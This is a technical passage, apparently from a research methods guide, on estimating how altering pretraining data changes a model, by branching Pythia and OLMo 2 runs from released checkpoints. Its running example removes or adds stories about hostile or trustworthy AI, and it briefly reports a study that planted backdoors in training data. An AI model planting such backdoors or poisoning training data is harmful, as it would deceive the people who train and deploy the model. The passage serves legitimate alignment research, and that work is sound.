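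An early branch avoids part of this problem. If the altered text continues to the end of training, the branched and from-scratch models finish on the same text, so neither has the advantage of recency. The branched model still misses the altered text from before the branch, and the 16-point gap between Tice and colleagues' two base models shows that this can have a large effect when the missing part is most of the run. A branch at *f* = 0.01 misses much less, but no one has measured how much smaller the error is. The earliest start from an ordinary run in these studies is Korbak and colleagues' switch at *f* = 0.5. Sam and colleagues started at *f* = 0.2, but from a model that had trained only on safe text.

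Until someone tests earlier branches, a result such as "withholding the stories lowered hostility by 7 points" is best reported as an estimate that could be too high or too low. A correction factor calculated from another outcome won't fix this, because in the same model a late start can recover the whole effect on jailbreaks and none of the effect on moral choices.

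## Working out what an early branch saves

A run from scratch that stops at horizon *h* costs *h* times as much as the full run. A branch that starts at *f* and stops at the same point costs *h* − *f*, so the share of the compute it saves is

share saved = *f* / *h*

The share of training that a branch saves is also the share of the training data that stays unaltered, because the model has already trained on the original text up to that point. A branch at 5 percent of a full-length run saves only 5 percent of the training. By then, a Pythia model has already trained on 25,000 hostile-AI stories if they again make up 1 percent of the text.

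Branching saves most of the training only when the branch starts late or is short. Nadkarni and colleagues branched at step 2,000 and trained for only 150 more steps. Biderman and colleagues, in their shorter pronoun experiment, branched 93 percent of the way through training. Both experiments saved 93 percent of the training because that share was complete before the data changed.

Branching one intervened run and one control from a published checkpoint saves 2*f* in total compared with training both from scratch. If no published checkpoint can be resumed and the researcher has to retrain the prefix, the saving falls to *f*.

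### What three branches cost

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that each weight contributes to a prediction, and the other four go into computing the gradients. If a model has *P* parameters and reads *N* tokens in its full run, then

compute ≈ 6 · *P* · *N* · (*h* − *f*)

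The table applies this to one run that continues to the end of training (*h* = 1). The first number in each cell is in units of 10²¹ operations, and the second is in GPU-days. Training a control as well doubles every figure.

| Model | From scratch | Branch at 1% | Branch at 10% | Branch at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B (A100) | 2.17 / 297 | 2.15 / 294 | 1.96 / 267 | 1.09 / 148 |
| Pythia 6.9B (A100) | 11.6 / 1,396 | 11.5 / 1,382 | 10.4 / 1,256 | 5.8 / 698 |
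| OLMo 2 1B (H100) | 26.0 / 2,314 | 25.7 / 2,291 | 23.4 / 2,083 | 13.0 / 1,157 |

The Pythia days come from the GPU-hours that Biderman and colleagues recorded for their own runs on A100s. The OLMo days are estimates based on the speed that Bordt and Pawelczyk reached with the same model, 210 billion tokens in 15 days on eight H100s. A100 days and H100 days aren't comparable, because the H100 is faster. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100.

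Training runs fall well short of the hardware's peak throughput. The Pythia runs reached about 30 percent of it, and Bordt and Pawelczyk's reached about 13 percent. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 32B Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 40,700 H100-days, or 30 percent of peak, including time lost to crashes. At 30 percent, a full run would take about 1,000 H100-days for OLMo 2 1B, 85 for Pythia 1.4B and 450 for Pythia 6.9B. These estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, so it's safest to time a few hundred steps before committing to a budget.

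The operation counts are also rough. They leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so they treat OLMo 2 1B as having 1.07 billion parameters. Walsh and colleagues' figure for the same model is a third higher, at 35 × 10²¹ operations, apparently because they count every parameter. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that train models, puts a short run of the OLMo 2 1B recipe at 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, where the formula gives 2.0 × 10²⁰. These errors don't change *f*/*h*, because the same ones affect both runs.

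At $2 per H100-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the full OLMo 2 1B run in the table costs about $111,000. Branching from a checkpoint 1 percent of the way through saves about $1,100. Getting an old checkpoint to resume properly could easily take more than $1,100 of someone's time.

### Stopping early

Lowering the horizon saves far more compute than branching early. A run from scratch that stops at *h* = 0.05 uses less compute than any full-length branch that starts before *f* = 0.95, and it has no residual exposure. However, stopping early introduces an error, *E*(0, *h*) − *E*(0, 1), which can be positive or negative because some effects appear only late in training and others fade.

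A shortened run also stops while the learning rate is still high. Pythia and OLMo 2 lower the rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first. A fifth of the way through the full run, both models' learning rates are still above 90 percent of their peak. Updates that large keep the weights fluctuating, so the model does worse than it could with the text it has been trained on. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues found that a cosine schedule gives the best model for a given number of tokens only if the curve ends at that number (*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, 2024).

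The remedy is a decay, or cooldown, which lowers the learning rate to zero over a short final stretch of training. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with a constant learning rate, followed by a linear decay over the last 20 percent of training. The model averaged 46.2 on standard benchmarks, compared with 46.3 using a full cosine schedule. In a smaller model trained for 200,000 steps, a decay over the last 5 percent nearly matched the cosine schedule.

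Both runs need the learning-rate decay, because it can change scores more than changing the text does. Walsh and colleagues took a 7B checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. With ordinary pretraining text, its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0. With six other mixtures of text, it ended between 73.5 and 75.7, so changing the text moved the score by at most 1.7 points. Comparing a decayed run on new text with the undecayed checkpoint would have wrongly credited the new text with about 4 points. Ai2 had already found that its first OLMo model improved after 1,000 more steps on the same dataset with a falling learning rate.

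In a small experiment, it's easy to credit the new data with a gain that may have come from the learning rate decay. Walsh and colleagues ran 19 short trials they call microanneals, each with a small set of math text mixed with web text. The trials used 130 billion tokens in total. One, with only 576 million tokens, raised the score on a sample of school math problems from 28.5 to 63.5. The decay can't explain that gain, since decaying on ordinary text lowered the math score slightly. The same trial raised the MMLU score from 59.8 to 60.1, but a longer decay on ordinary text raised it to 61.8, so there's no reason to credit the math text with the MMLU gain.

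The learning rate should decay over the same number of steps in both runs, on altered text in the intervened run and on original text in the control. But Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of text fades less when a model trains on it at a low learning rate, so the last few billion tokens of a shortened run have more influence than they would have had in the middle of a full run.

Decays also reduce the compute needed to test several horizons. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a 1B OLMo 2 model trained on 200 billion tokens. Copies taken along the way were each decayed over 5 billion tokens before further training. An experimenter could do the same with the intervened run and the control, scoring both at *h* = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. If the decay takes up the last tenth of the training to each horizon, the three scores require 0.215 of a full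 run's compute for each arm, compared with 0.35 for three separate runs. An effect that keeps growing from one horizon to the next suggests that the shortest run understates it. Hägele and colleagues estimate that reusing long runs this way would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla scaling experiments by more than half.

Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints takes even less compute. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its models, estimates that this could save about 4 trillion tokens of separate decay runs on a schedule like that model's. Averaging seems to work best as a substitute for short decays. Hägele and colleagues found that it improved a model trained at a constant learning rate, but the model still performed worse than one trained with a real decay. Averages are fine for monitoring a run, but the final comparison should use the decay.

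### Ten experiments in one short run

Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, did a short run from scratch. They started OLMo 2 1B from its original initial weights and trained it for 100,000 steps, about 5 percent of the full run's tokens, on the original batches with their alterations. They followed the original learning-rate schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the control, they took the released model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it through the same 10,000-step decay on unaltered text, so it needed a tenth of the compute of the altered run.

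At $2 per GPU-hour, the intervened run's 15 days on eight H100s would cost about $5,800. Branching the same model at *f* = 0.01 and training to the end would take 19 times as much compute, and the model would already have been trained on 40 billion tokens of original text before the branch.

The run also included ten experiments at once, which lowers the cost to about $580 each. Together they altered 1.8 percent of the training text. One added passages about invented people and things, one added math problems, one leaked the answers to benchmark questions, and one planted backdoors. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same broad conclusions. The model answered 55.2 percent of held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for the control.

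Sharing a run works only if the experiments don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk require each experiment's outcome to have the same distribution whether or not the other nine are present. To test this beforehand, they briefly trained a released checkpoint on text from one experiment at a time, using about 1 percent of the data, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interference. The method can detect interference, since training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a related set by 6.2 points. But it wasn't suitable for one of the ten experiments, and a brief test could miss interactions that build up over a whole run.

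Combining two experiments in one run calls for caution when they target similar behaviors or when one changes a large share of the text. Stories about hostile AI and stories about trustworthy AI target similar behaviors, so they need separate runs. Either set could probably share a run with a test of invented facts.

How well such a short run stands in for a finished model is harder to say. The control averaged 43.0 across 16 benchmarks, which is 94 percent of the 45.8 that the released model scored after 4 trillion tokens. This makes the two look closer than they are:

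- Guessing earns a large part of the score on many of these tests.
- The short model had a full decay, but the long one didn't. Ai2 planned its cosine curve for 5 trillion tokens and cut it off at 4 trillion, when the learning rate was still about 19 percent of its peak.
- Neither model had been through midtraining. According to Walsh and colleagues, that stage raised the 1B model's score on school math problems from 3.3 to 43.8 and its MMLU score from 26.9, near chance, to 44.3.

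Midtraining on 50 billion tokens would add about a quarter to the compute needed for the short run. It may be worthwhile if the test of a disposition needs a model that can follow a scenario, but the control would need midtraining too.

Using a smaller model also saves compute, with a similar risk of missing effects that appear in larger ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their run at four model sizes and found that effects generally grew with size. The smallest model, with 179 million parameters, still learned a backdoor and some invented facts, but only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the math problems.

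### Spending a fixed budget

A branch can still be worth its bias if the savings pay for more repeats. With *n* pairs of runs, each an intervened run and its own control, the expected squared error of the estimated effect is

squared error = bias(*f*)² + *v* / *n*

Here bias(*f*) is *E*(*f*, *h*) − *E*(0, *h*), the error from branching late, and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two runs in a pair. If repeated runs vary independently with standard deviation σ, then *v* = 2σ².

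Suppose that σ is 2 points, *h* = 1, and the budget covers four full runs. That is enough for two pairs from scratch or four pairs from a halfway branch. The variance *v* is 8, so noise adds 8/2 = 4 to the squared error from scratch and 8/4 = 2 with the branch. The branch has the lower squared error only if its squared bias is below 2, or its bias is under about 1.4 points.

More generally, a budget of *b* full runs buys *b* / [2(*h* − *f*)] pairs, and the branch wins if

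|bias(*f*)| < 2σ · √(*f* / *b*)

If both designs use the same horizon, its length doesn't affect the limit on bias. With the same σ and the same four-run budget, the limit is 0.63 points for a branch at 10 percent and 0.2 points for a branch at 1 percent. An early branch should have less bias, but its limit is also lower. A larger budget lowers the limit too, because repeats reduce noise but not bias. With sixteen runs, the limit for the halfway branch is 0.7 points.

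These limits overstate what an early branch saves, because they count fractions of a pair. Branching at 5 percent lets an experimenter run 20 pairs with the compute that 19 would need from scratch. With enough compute for only four full runs, it allows two pairs, the same as training from scratch, and adds a bias. The experimenter would need to branch at *f* = 1/3 to run a third pair. Saving compute is therefore a poor reason to branch early when the budget is small and the runs cover the full horizon.

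A late branch may well have a bias above 1.4 points. In Tice and colleagues' base models, starting at *f* = 0.91 moved the result by 3 points for aligned text and by 16 for misaligned text, though chance may account for some of that. An experimenter can learn the bias of a new branch only by comparing branching with training from scratch, perhaps on a smaller model.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Four pairs that start from the same checkpoint share whatever was unusual about the training before it, and averaging over them doesn't remove that effect, so the extra pairs are worth somewhat less than the formula implies.

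### Using one control more than once

Using the released model as the control, as Biderman and colleagues did in their pronoun experiments, halves the compute needed for a single comparison. This isn't an advantage of branching, because a run from scratch gets the same saving if the developers have published the initial weights.

Using the released run as the control makes the comparison somewhat less valid. The released run used the developers' own hardware and software, and any fault in how the branch resumes will look like an effect of the text. Most models also have only one released run, so its random variation affects every comparison. If each run has variance σ², the estimate from *m* intervened runs and one control has variance σ²/*m* + σ², and adding intervened runs can't bring this below σ².

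In the four-run example, training all four runs from scratch with the intervention and comparing them with the released model gives a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Two ordinary pairs give 4, so using the released model as the only control makes the estimate worse. Adding it to two intervened runs and two new controls lowers the variance to about 3.3, provided the new controls reproduce the released run well enough to be pooled with it. A researcher with enough compute for only one run has to use the released model as the control.

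Several interventions can also share a control, as long as they have the same branch point, horizon and decay. Four interventions then take five runs instead of eight. But if that one control scores 2 points too high for hostility, all four interventions will seem to lower hostility by 2 points, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A second control reduces this shared error. With σ = 2, the six runs give each comparison a variance of 6, whereas four separate pairs take eight runs and give a variance of 8. For *k* interventions, the most precise way to divide a fixed number of runs is to repeat the control about √*k* times as often as each intervention.

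## Altering the data and running the control

After setting the branch point, horizon and number of runs, a researcher has to change some of the training text and keep everything else the same. Nadkarni and colleagues did this for OLMo 2, and their experiments show what can go wrong at each stage, from choosing test items to retraining.

### Choosing the test items

In their main experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues tested the model on simple facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris. They gave the model the start of a sentence, and it had to rank the right ending above other candidates. They kept only facts the model had just learned, meaning it first got them right at the end of the segment they planned to alter. Each segment yielded between 62 and 367 such facts.

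Choosing items this way inflates the model's score at the checkpoint used for choosing. The effect is clearest in their later experiments with exam questions, where they chose only questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint. When they retrained it on the same original text, it answered only 78 to 90 percent of them correctly. Some of the questions had been borderline, and small random differences between runs were enough to change the model's answers. If they had compared the altered run with the original checkpoint, they would have attributed to the edit a drop of 10 to 22 percentage points that occurred even without it.

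The same thing would happen with hostile-AI stories. If a researcher keeps only the scenarios in which the released model picks the hostile option, hostility will probably fall in any rerun, whatever text it trains on. Taking the baseline from a fresh control run, or using every scenario, avoids this problem.

### Finding the documents

For the simple facts, Nadkarni and colleagues searched the segment for documents that contain both names, such as "France" and "Paris". Exam questions often have no obvious pair of names, so for these they used two search methods. One scores documents by the keywords they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. The other converts questions and documents into lists of numbers (embeddings) and looks for similar lists. They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. Replacing 2,000 made very little difference.

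All these methods are rough. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matches, and it found enough information to answer the question in only 10 to 61 percent of them, depending on the test and the search method. One of the researchers checked a smaller sample by hand and agreed with GPT-5 moderately often.

A search also misses relevant documents. In an experiment that removes text, this error is more serious than removing irrelevant documents, because the model still trains on the ones the search missed. It is also harder to measure. If one document in 1,000 is a hostile-AI story and the filter catches 90 percent of these stories, about one in 10,000 of the remaining documents is a story it missed. Someone would have to judge about 100,000 of the remaining documents to find ten.

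### Changing the text and nothing else

Pythia is trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so deleting a 6,000-token story from the training data moves all the later text up by 6,000 tokens. Every later sequence then differs from its counterpart in the control run. Replacing the story with 6,000 tokens of other text avoids this.

Nadkarni and colleagues found replacements with the same number of tokens for more than 96 percent of documents. The other replacements were a few tokens too long, so the researchers shifted the rest of the sequence to the right and cut off the end. Banaei and colleagues replaced whole 4,096-token chunks of OLMo 2's midtraining data and filled any leftover space with the original text. New text can likewise displace ordinary documents, so that both runs read the same number of tokens.

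Nadkarni and colleagues took their replacement text from the next segment of the training data, which was harmless because their runs stopped before reaching that segment. In a branch that continues to the end of training, the model would be trained on those documents twice, so text the original run never reached is a better source. The standard Pythia runs left about 34 billion tokens of the Pile unused, and the OLMo 2 run that Banaei and colleagues repeated left out about 3 percent of its chunks.

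The replacement text also matters. If news articles replace hostile-AI stories, the intervened model is also trained on less fiction, which could change its behavior for reasons unrelated to AI. Stories of similar length and style on other subjects are a closer match. A researcher can instead rewrite the stories so that the AI behaves well, but this removes examples of hostile AI and adds examples of well-behaved AI, so the researcher can't tell which change affected the model.

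Edits can range from a few words to whole documents. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that a small edit may have no measurable effect, while replacing many documents also changes the subject matter and word frequencies. They measured how much each edit changed token frequencies, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The change was at most 0.017 when they replaced documents that contained both names, and up to 0.096 when they replaced every document that contained either name.

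A researcher should search the displaced text for the topic under study. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, some of the displaced chunks turned out to contain earlier versions of Wikipedia pages they were testing, so the edit removed relevant text as well as adding it. A researcher should also confirm that the inserted text contributes to training. Two of the documents inserted in that experiment did not, because the OLMo training code skips chunks in which a short run of tokens repeats many times.

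With the new data files ready, the intervened run resumes from the branch point, with all unaltered batches in their original order.

### What happened when OLMo 2 lost its recent facts

Nadkarni and colleagues altered 500-step segments (about 1 billion tokens each) for the 1B model, starting at steps 1,500 and 2,500. They altered 150-step segments (about 0.6 billion tokens each) for the 7B model, starting at steps 2,000 and 3,000. They ran each condition five times.

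| Change | Documents replaced | Tokens replaced | Result on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace documents with both names | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline |
| replace documents with either name | 17–44% | 28–53% | the model did not learn the facts |
| bring forward documents with both names | 1.3–9.9% | 2.5–18.3% | accuracy rose, but not to 100% |

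The baseline always picks the most common answer for each type of fact. If the model had learned the facts entirely from recent documents that contained both names, replacing those documents should have lowered its accuracy to that baseline.

One likely reason it didn't is that the edit left earlier mentions in place. The edit to the 1B model at step 1,500 covered 500 steps, but the model had already trained for 1,500. If a pair of names turns up at a steady rate, the edit removed only a quarter of the co-occurrences the model would have seen by step 2,000. For the 7B model at step 3,000, it removed about 5 percent. Given how much earlier text remained, it is more surprising that accuracy fell as much as it did. The model had only just learned these facts, so removing a few recent mentions may have been enough for it to lose them.

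Earlier text can't be the whole explanation. Replacing documents that contained either name also left the earlier text untouched, yet it stopped the learning completely. Documents that mention only France, or only Paris, must therefore contribute something. The model may combine information from several documents, or it may need to be trained regularly on each name. The larger edit replaced up to half the tokens in a segment, which could have harmed the model in other ways, but accuracy on facts outside the chosen set hardly changed.

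The results on the exam questions followed the same pattern. The table shows accuracy on questions the model had just learned, averaged over three runs. Guessing the most common answer would score 25 to 28 percent.

| Model and test | Control | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
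| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

These edits replaced between 3.5 and 21 percent of the documents in a segment. Replacing keyword matches always had the larger effect, and GPT-5 had also rated them more relevant. The measured effect of a topic therefore depends on the quality of the search. A weak result for hostile-AI stories could mean that the stories matter little or that the filter found the wrong ones.

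### Swapping pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens of Pythia's training data, or 7 percent of training. The edit applied to a handful of words wherever they appeared, so it needed no search. They resumed training from the checkpoint just before those tokens for the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4B model, they also did a longer run that altered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 percent.

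They measured gender bias with two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. WinoBias uses sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Given a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" could stand in for "the librarian". A score of 1 means it always follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence.

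On WinoBias, the score fell in every model. The 6.9B model ended up below 0.5, so its answers went against the stereotype more often than with it. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models remained about as good at predicting the last word of a passage, so the edit doesn't seem to have damaged them in general.

Neither benchmark was meant for models like Pythia, and the adapted version of WinoBias can make a model that always answers "her" look unbiased. If half the jobs are stereotypically female, that model scores 0.5, the same as a model with no bias. A model trained on 21 billion tokens with "she" in place of "he" may favor "her" in this way. But a general preference for "her" can't push the score below 0.5 in a balanced test, so the 6.9B model, which did score below 0.5, probably changed in some other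 way too.

CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuate during ordinary training, and Biderman and colleagues say they don't know whether the bias is changing or the test is unreliable. They describe a single altered run for each size and length, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary between repeats.

The experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues on OLMo 2 avoids some of these problems. They swapped pronouns to go against the stereotype, and only in documents that mention a job for which the model showed bias. In their version of WinoBias, the model picks which of two people, identified by their jobs, a pronoun refers to, so a general preference for "her" favors neither answer. They compared accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype with accuracy on sentences that go against it. The gap narrowed in both models, although the edit changed less than 1 percent of the tokens. The test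 sets were small, with 18 and 29 sentence pairs for the 7B model.

Researchers can test the pronoun result further without retraining anything. EleutherAI has released the 1.4B model from the shorter experiment and recommends using it only to study the influence of pronouns. The model from the longer experiment is on Hugging Face as *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped*, but only with its final weights. Researchers can score both models on better tests of bias, but they can't use the final weights alone to see when the bias changed during training on the altered data.

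### What the model has already read

The models in the pronoun experiment had more exposure to the original pronouns than the branch fractions suggest. Biderman and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, which began a second pass through that text after 207 billion tokens, about 69 percent of the way through training. The two branches started after 237 billion and 279 billion tokens. By then, each model had already trained on the original version of every passage the researchers were about to change.

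The experiment therefore shows that training on the altered pronouns can override earlier training on the original ones. It doesn't show what happens when a model never sees the originals. If a corpus repeats, a branch that starts after the first pass is unsuitable for studying what a model would learn from scratch, even if the branch starts fairly early in training.

Unlike adding new text, removing text almost always leaves some residual exposure. If unwanted text is a share *p* of the corpus and is evenly spread, then at step *s*, with *B* tokens per step,

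residual exposure = *p* · *s* · *B*

A Pythia branch at step 14,000, about 10 percent of the way through training, starts from a model that has already read 29.4 billion tokens. If 0.1 percent of tokens are unwanted, the model has read about 29 million of them. The data order is published, so a researcher can run the filter over the early batches and count the actual number. This is worth doing because a rare kind of text may be unevenly spread.

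Any unwanted tokens the filter misses add to the total. About 270 million remain after step 14,000, and a filter that catches 90 percent of them lets 27 million through, nearly as many as the model had already trained on. Branching at step 7,000 would cut the exposure by about 15 million tokens. Keeping the branch at step 14,000 and raising the catch rate to 95 percent would cut it by about 14 million, possibly with less work.

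The comparison isn't exact, because a from-scratch run with the same filter would miss the same share of documents. Missed documents weaken the effect in both designs, while residual exposure makes the branch differ from the from-scratch run. A researcher studying the stories' effect has to consider both, but one who only wants to know how well the branch imitates a from-scratch run can concentrate on residual exposure.

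### Matching the dose

Two branches that use the same recipe at different points in training get different doses. If the altered text makes up a share *c* of everything the model reads after the branch, then

dose = *c* · *N* · (*h* − *f*)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the full run. Suppose a researcher adds stories about trustworthy AI to Pythia's training text at a rate of 1 percent and trains to the end. A branch at *f* = 0.1 includes 2.7 billion tokens of stories, and a branch at *f* = 0.5 includes 1.5 billion. If the earlier branch has a larger effect, the extra stories may be the reason, and the timing may not matter.

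The researcher could give both branches 1.5 billion tokens of stories by lowering the rate in the earlier branch to 0.56 percent, but the stories would then be further apart, giving the model more time to forget one before the next one appears. Keeping the rate at 1 percent and stopping the stories early would also equalize the dose, but the earlier branch would then train on a long stretch of ordinary text before the final test. The researcher can't vary the starting point while holding the dose, the rate and the time since the last story all constant.

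When a branch stands in for training from scratch, it makes sense to hold the rate constant, because the from-scratch run would have the same rate. The branch then gets a slightly smaller dose, and the shortfall is part of the error being estimated. A comparison between branch points needs at least one extra run with a matched dose. When the edit removes text, the experimenter can match the doses by withholding only a random subset of the unwanted documents from the earlier branch, so that both branches lose the same number of tokens.

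Repeated text counts toward the dose each time the model trains on it. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers between 1 and 32 times, and the average effect on the papers' log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.73 for 32. The effect on a disposition may be less proportional, since a model that almost always behaves well has little room to improve.

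Doses are best reported as a share of tokens as well as of documents, because the two shares can differ widely. In the 1B model's segment from step 5,500, Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns in 12 percent of documents but altered only 0.6 percent of tokens. In their fact experiments, documents with both names were longer than average, so replacing 2.9 percent of the documents in one segment replaced 6.1 percent of its tokens.

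### A placebo edit

Any edit on a large scale may do something to the model apart from its intended effect. Swapped pronouns produce odd sentences, such as "John lost her hat", and replacement documents may be cleaner or duller than those they replace. A placebo edit changes the same amount of text in the same way but leaves out the part that is supposed to matter. The researcher then has three kinds of run to compare:

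effect of the topic = *Y*(altered) − *Y*(placebo)

effect of editing as such = *Y*(placebo) − *Y*(original)

For hostile-AI stories, the placebo run could replace an equal number of other stories, such as detective stories, with texts from the same replacement pool. If hostility falls as much in the placebo run as in the intervened run, the drop was not due to removing AI stories in particular. The placebo run also shows whether replacing that much fiction hurts the model's general ability.

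A good placebo for the pronoun experiment would change as many pronouns as the original edit did, but only in documents that mention no jobs. The models would still train on far more feminine pronouns than before, while the text about movers and librarians would stay the same. If the bias score fell as much as it did after the original edit, that would suggest the models had mainly become more likely to predict "her" overall.

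Nadkarni and colleagues ran a related check. They usually substituted unrelated text for documents that contained both names, but in one version they used documents that expressed the same kind of fact about other names, such as other countries and their capitals. The model's accuracy on the chosen facts fell by about as much as it did with unrelated text, so the loss came from removing the specific pair of names and not from a shortage of text about capital cities.

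A placebo increases the number of runs by half, which a small budget may not cover. Banaei and colleagues had one check that required no extra training. They scored both models at every saved checkpoint and found that, before a document entered the training data, the difference attributable to it stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. A researcher can run the same check by leaving the data unaltered for the first few hundred steps of the intervened run. If the two runs already differ systematically during those steps, something other than the text has changed.

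### Replaying an unaltered segment

A useful first step is to replay an unaltered segment and compare the result with the next released checkpoint, to confirm that the setup can repeat the original training.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to reproduce Pythia's training that never achieved an exact match. The largest difference came from gradient accumulation, which lets a few GPUs process a large batch in several parts. For the 2.8B model, splitting each GPU's share of the batch into 32 parts produced weights at a distance of 3.75 from the released ones, compared with 2.72 for 16 parts and 2.36 for 8. GPU type and software version made little difference.

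The replays were mainly meant to find out which data the deduplicated 2.8B model was trained on. Replays on the standard Pile consistently came closer to the released checkpoints than replays on the deduplicated version, so the model was probably trained on the wrong corpus. An experimenter who relied on the model's name would have altered text in batches that were never used to train it. At the time, the released files for the standard 2.8B model also had a fault, since one format stored the same weights under every step number. EleutherAI was fixing the files, but comparing two consecutive checkpoints takes only a minute and would reveal this fault.

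The 70M model served as a check on the method, since there was no reason to doubt its training data. The table shows how far the replayed weights were from the released ones after training from step 0.

| Step | Correct corpus | Wrong corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| 1,000 | 113.3 | 121.7 |

At step 128, the wrong corpus left the weights 30 percent further away than the correct one did. By step 1,000 the difference was only 7 percent, because the replay on the correct corpus had also drifted far, so a longer replay is not always a better test. The drift is probably slower later in training, but Pythia's checkpoints are then 1,000 steps apart, so a shorter comparison isn't available.

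Weight distance is also a poor test of whether the batches are in the right order. Replaying the 70M model on differently shuffled sequences from the same files gave a distance of 3.93 at step 128, almost the same as the 3.89 with the default order. Checking the order requires reading the contents of particular batches. Banaei and colleagues compared every inserted chunk and 20,000 randomly chosen unaltered chunks with their master copy, and repeated much of this check each time they restarted the run.

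It is also safer to run the developers' own code than to rewrite it from the settings file. The settings file for OLMo 2's midtraining gives a value for one term in the training loss, but the trainer ignores it and uses a value ten times as large. Someone who rewrote the trainer from that file would have trained a slightly different model.

### Why identical runs differ

Two runs with the same starting weights, text and settings still diverge because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives a result that differs in its last digits from adding 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. GPUs add many values in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Each tiny difference then alters the next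 update, which alters the one after it.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that two post-training runs with the same base model, seed and division of work across GPUs had identical losses for only the first two steps. The study also repeated the pretraining of a 150M model from Ai2's DataDecide suite on a different type of GPU. When the weights were compared, the rerun was about four-fifths as far from the released run with the same seed as from released runs with other seeds. A large distance between a rerun and the released model may therefore be normal.

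Settings that force a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order can make reruns identical, but they don't remove the noise from the comparison. An edit to the text also changes the updates, and those changes grow just as rounding differences do. The researcher would get the same difference between the intervened run and the control every time, but couldn't tell how much of it was noise.

The practical answer is to repeat both runs and compare averages. If the scores have standard deviations *s*ₐ across altered runs and *s*ₒ across control runs, and there are *n* of each, then

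standard error of the difference = √[(*s*ₐ² + *s*ₒ²) / *n*]

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced keyword matches for MMLU, the 1B model's accuracy on it fell by 13.8 points, with a standard error of 0.6. That drop is far too large to be chance. Replacing embedding matches lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which could easily be noise with only three runs of each kind. When they instead added embedding matches to promote learning on OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but the standard error was 3.4, so we can't tell whether the added matches helped or hurt.

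Small test sets make the scores noisier. The OpenBookQA test for suppressing learning in the 1B model had 47 questions, so each question was worth about 2 percentage points. Scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and not just whether that answer ranked first, uses more of the information in each question and avoids sudden flips between right and wrong.

### Comparing target items with the rest

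Each run should also take tests the edit was not meant to affect. Subtracting the change on those from the change on the target items gives the specific effect:

specific effect = [*Y*(altered) − *Y*(control)] on target items − [*Y*(altered) − *Y*(control)] on other items

Nadkarni and colleagues used all the facts outside their chosen set as the other items. The model's scores on those facts barely moved, so the edits had not simply made the model worse.

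Choosing the comparison items takes some care because training on one text can also make similar texts more probable. Banaei and colleagues added arXiv papers to OLMo 2's training data and found that arXiv papers the model had not been trained on also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token. The added papers gained only another 0.023. Comparing them with text from another source would have overstated the effect of training on a particular paper.

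To separate the two, they sorted documents into pairs of similar length, subject and difficulty before training, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert. One group of pairs was not closely matched, because the inserted papers were in one file format and their partners in another. The control model, which had been trained on neither, could already distinguish the two sets most of the time. Scoring the control on both sets first is worthwhile because any difference there can't come from the edit.

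For a disposition, the spread of the effect to other situations may be the main interest. If removing hostile-AI stories makes a model less hostile in situations unlike any in the stories, subtracting that change would remove the main finding. The better comparison is with scenarios in which a human character faces the same choice. Less hostility in both AI and human characters would suggest an effect of training on less text about villains in general, while a drop only in AI characters would point to what the model has learned about AI.

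## Checking a branched result against training from scratch

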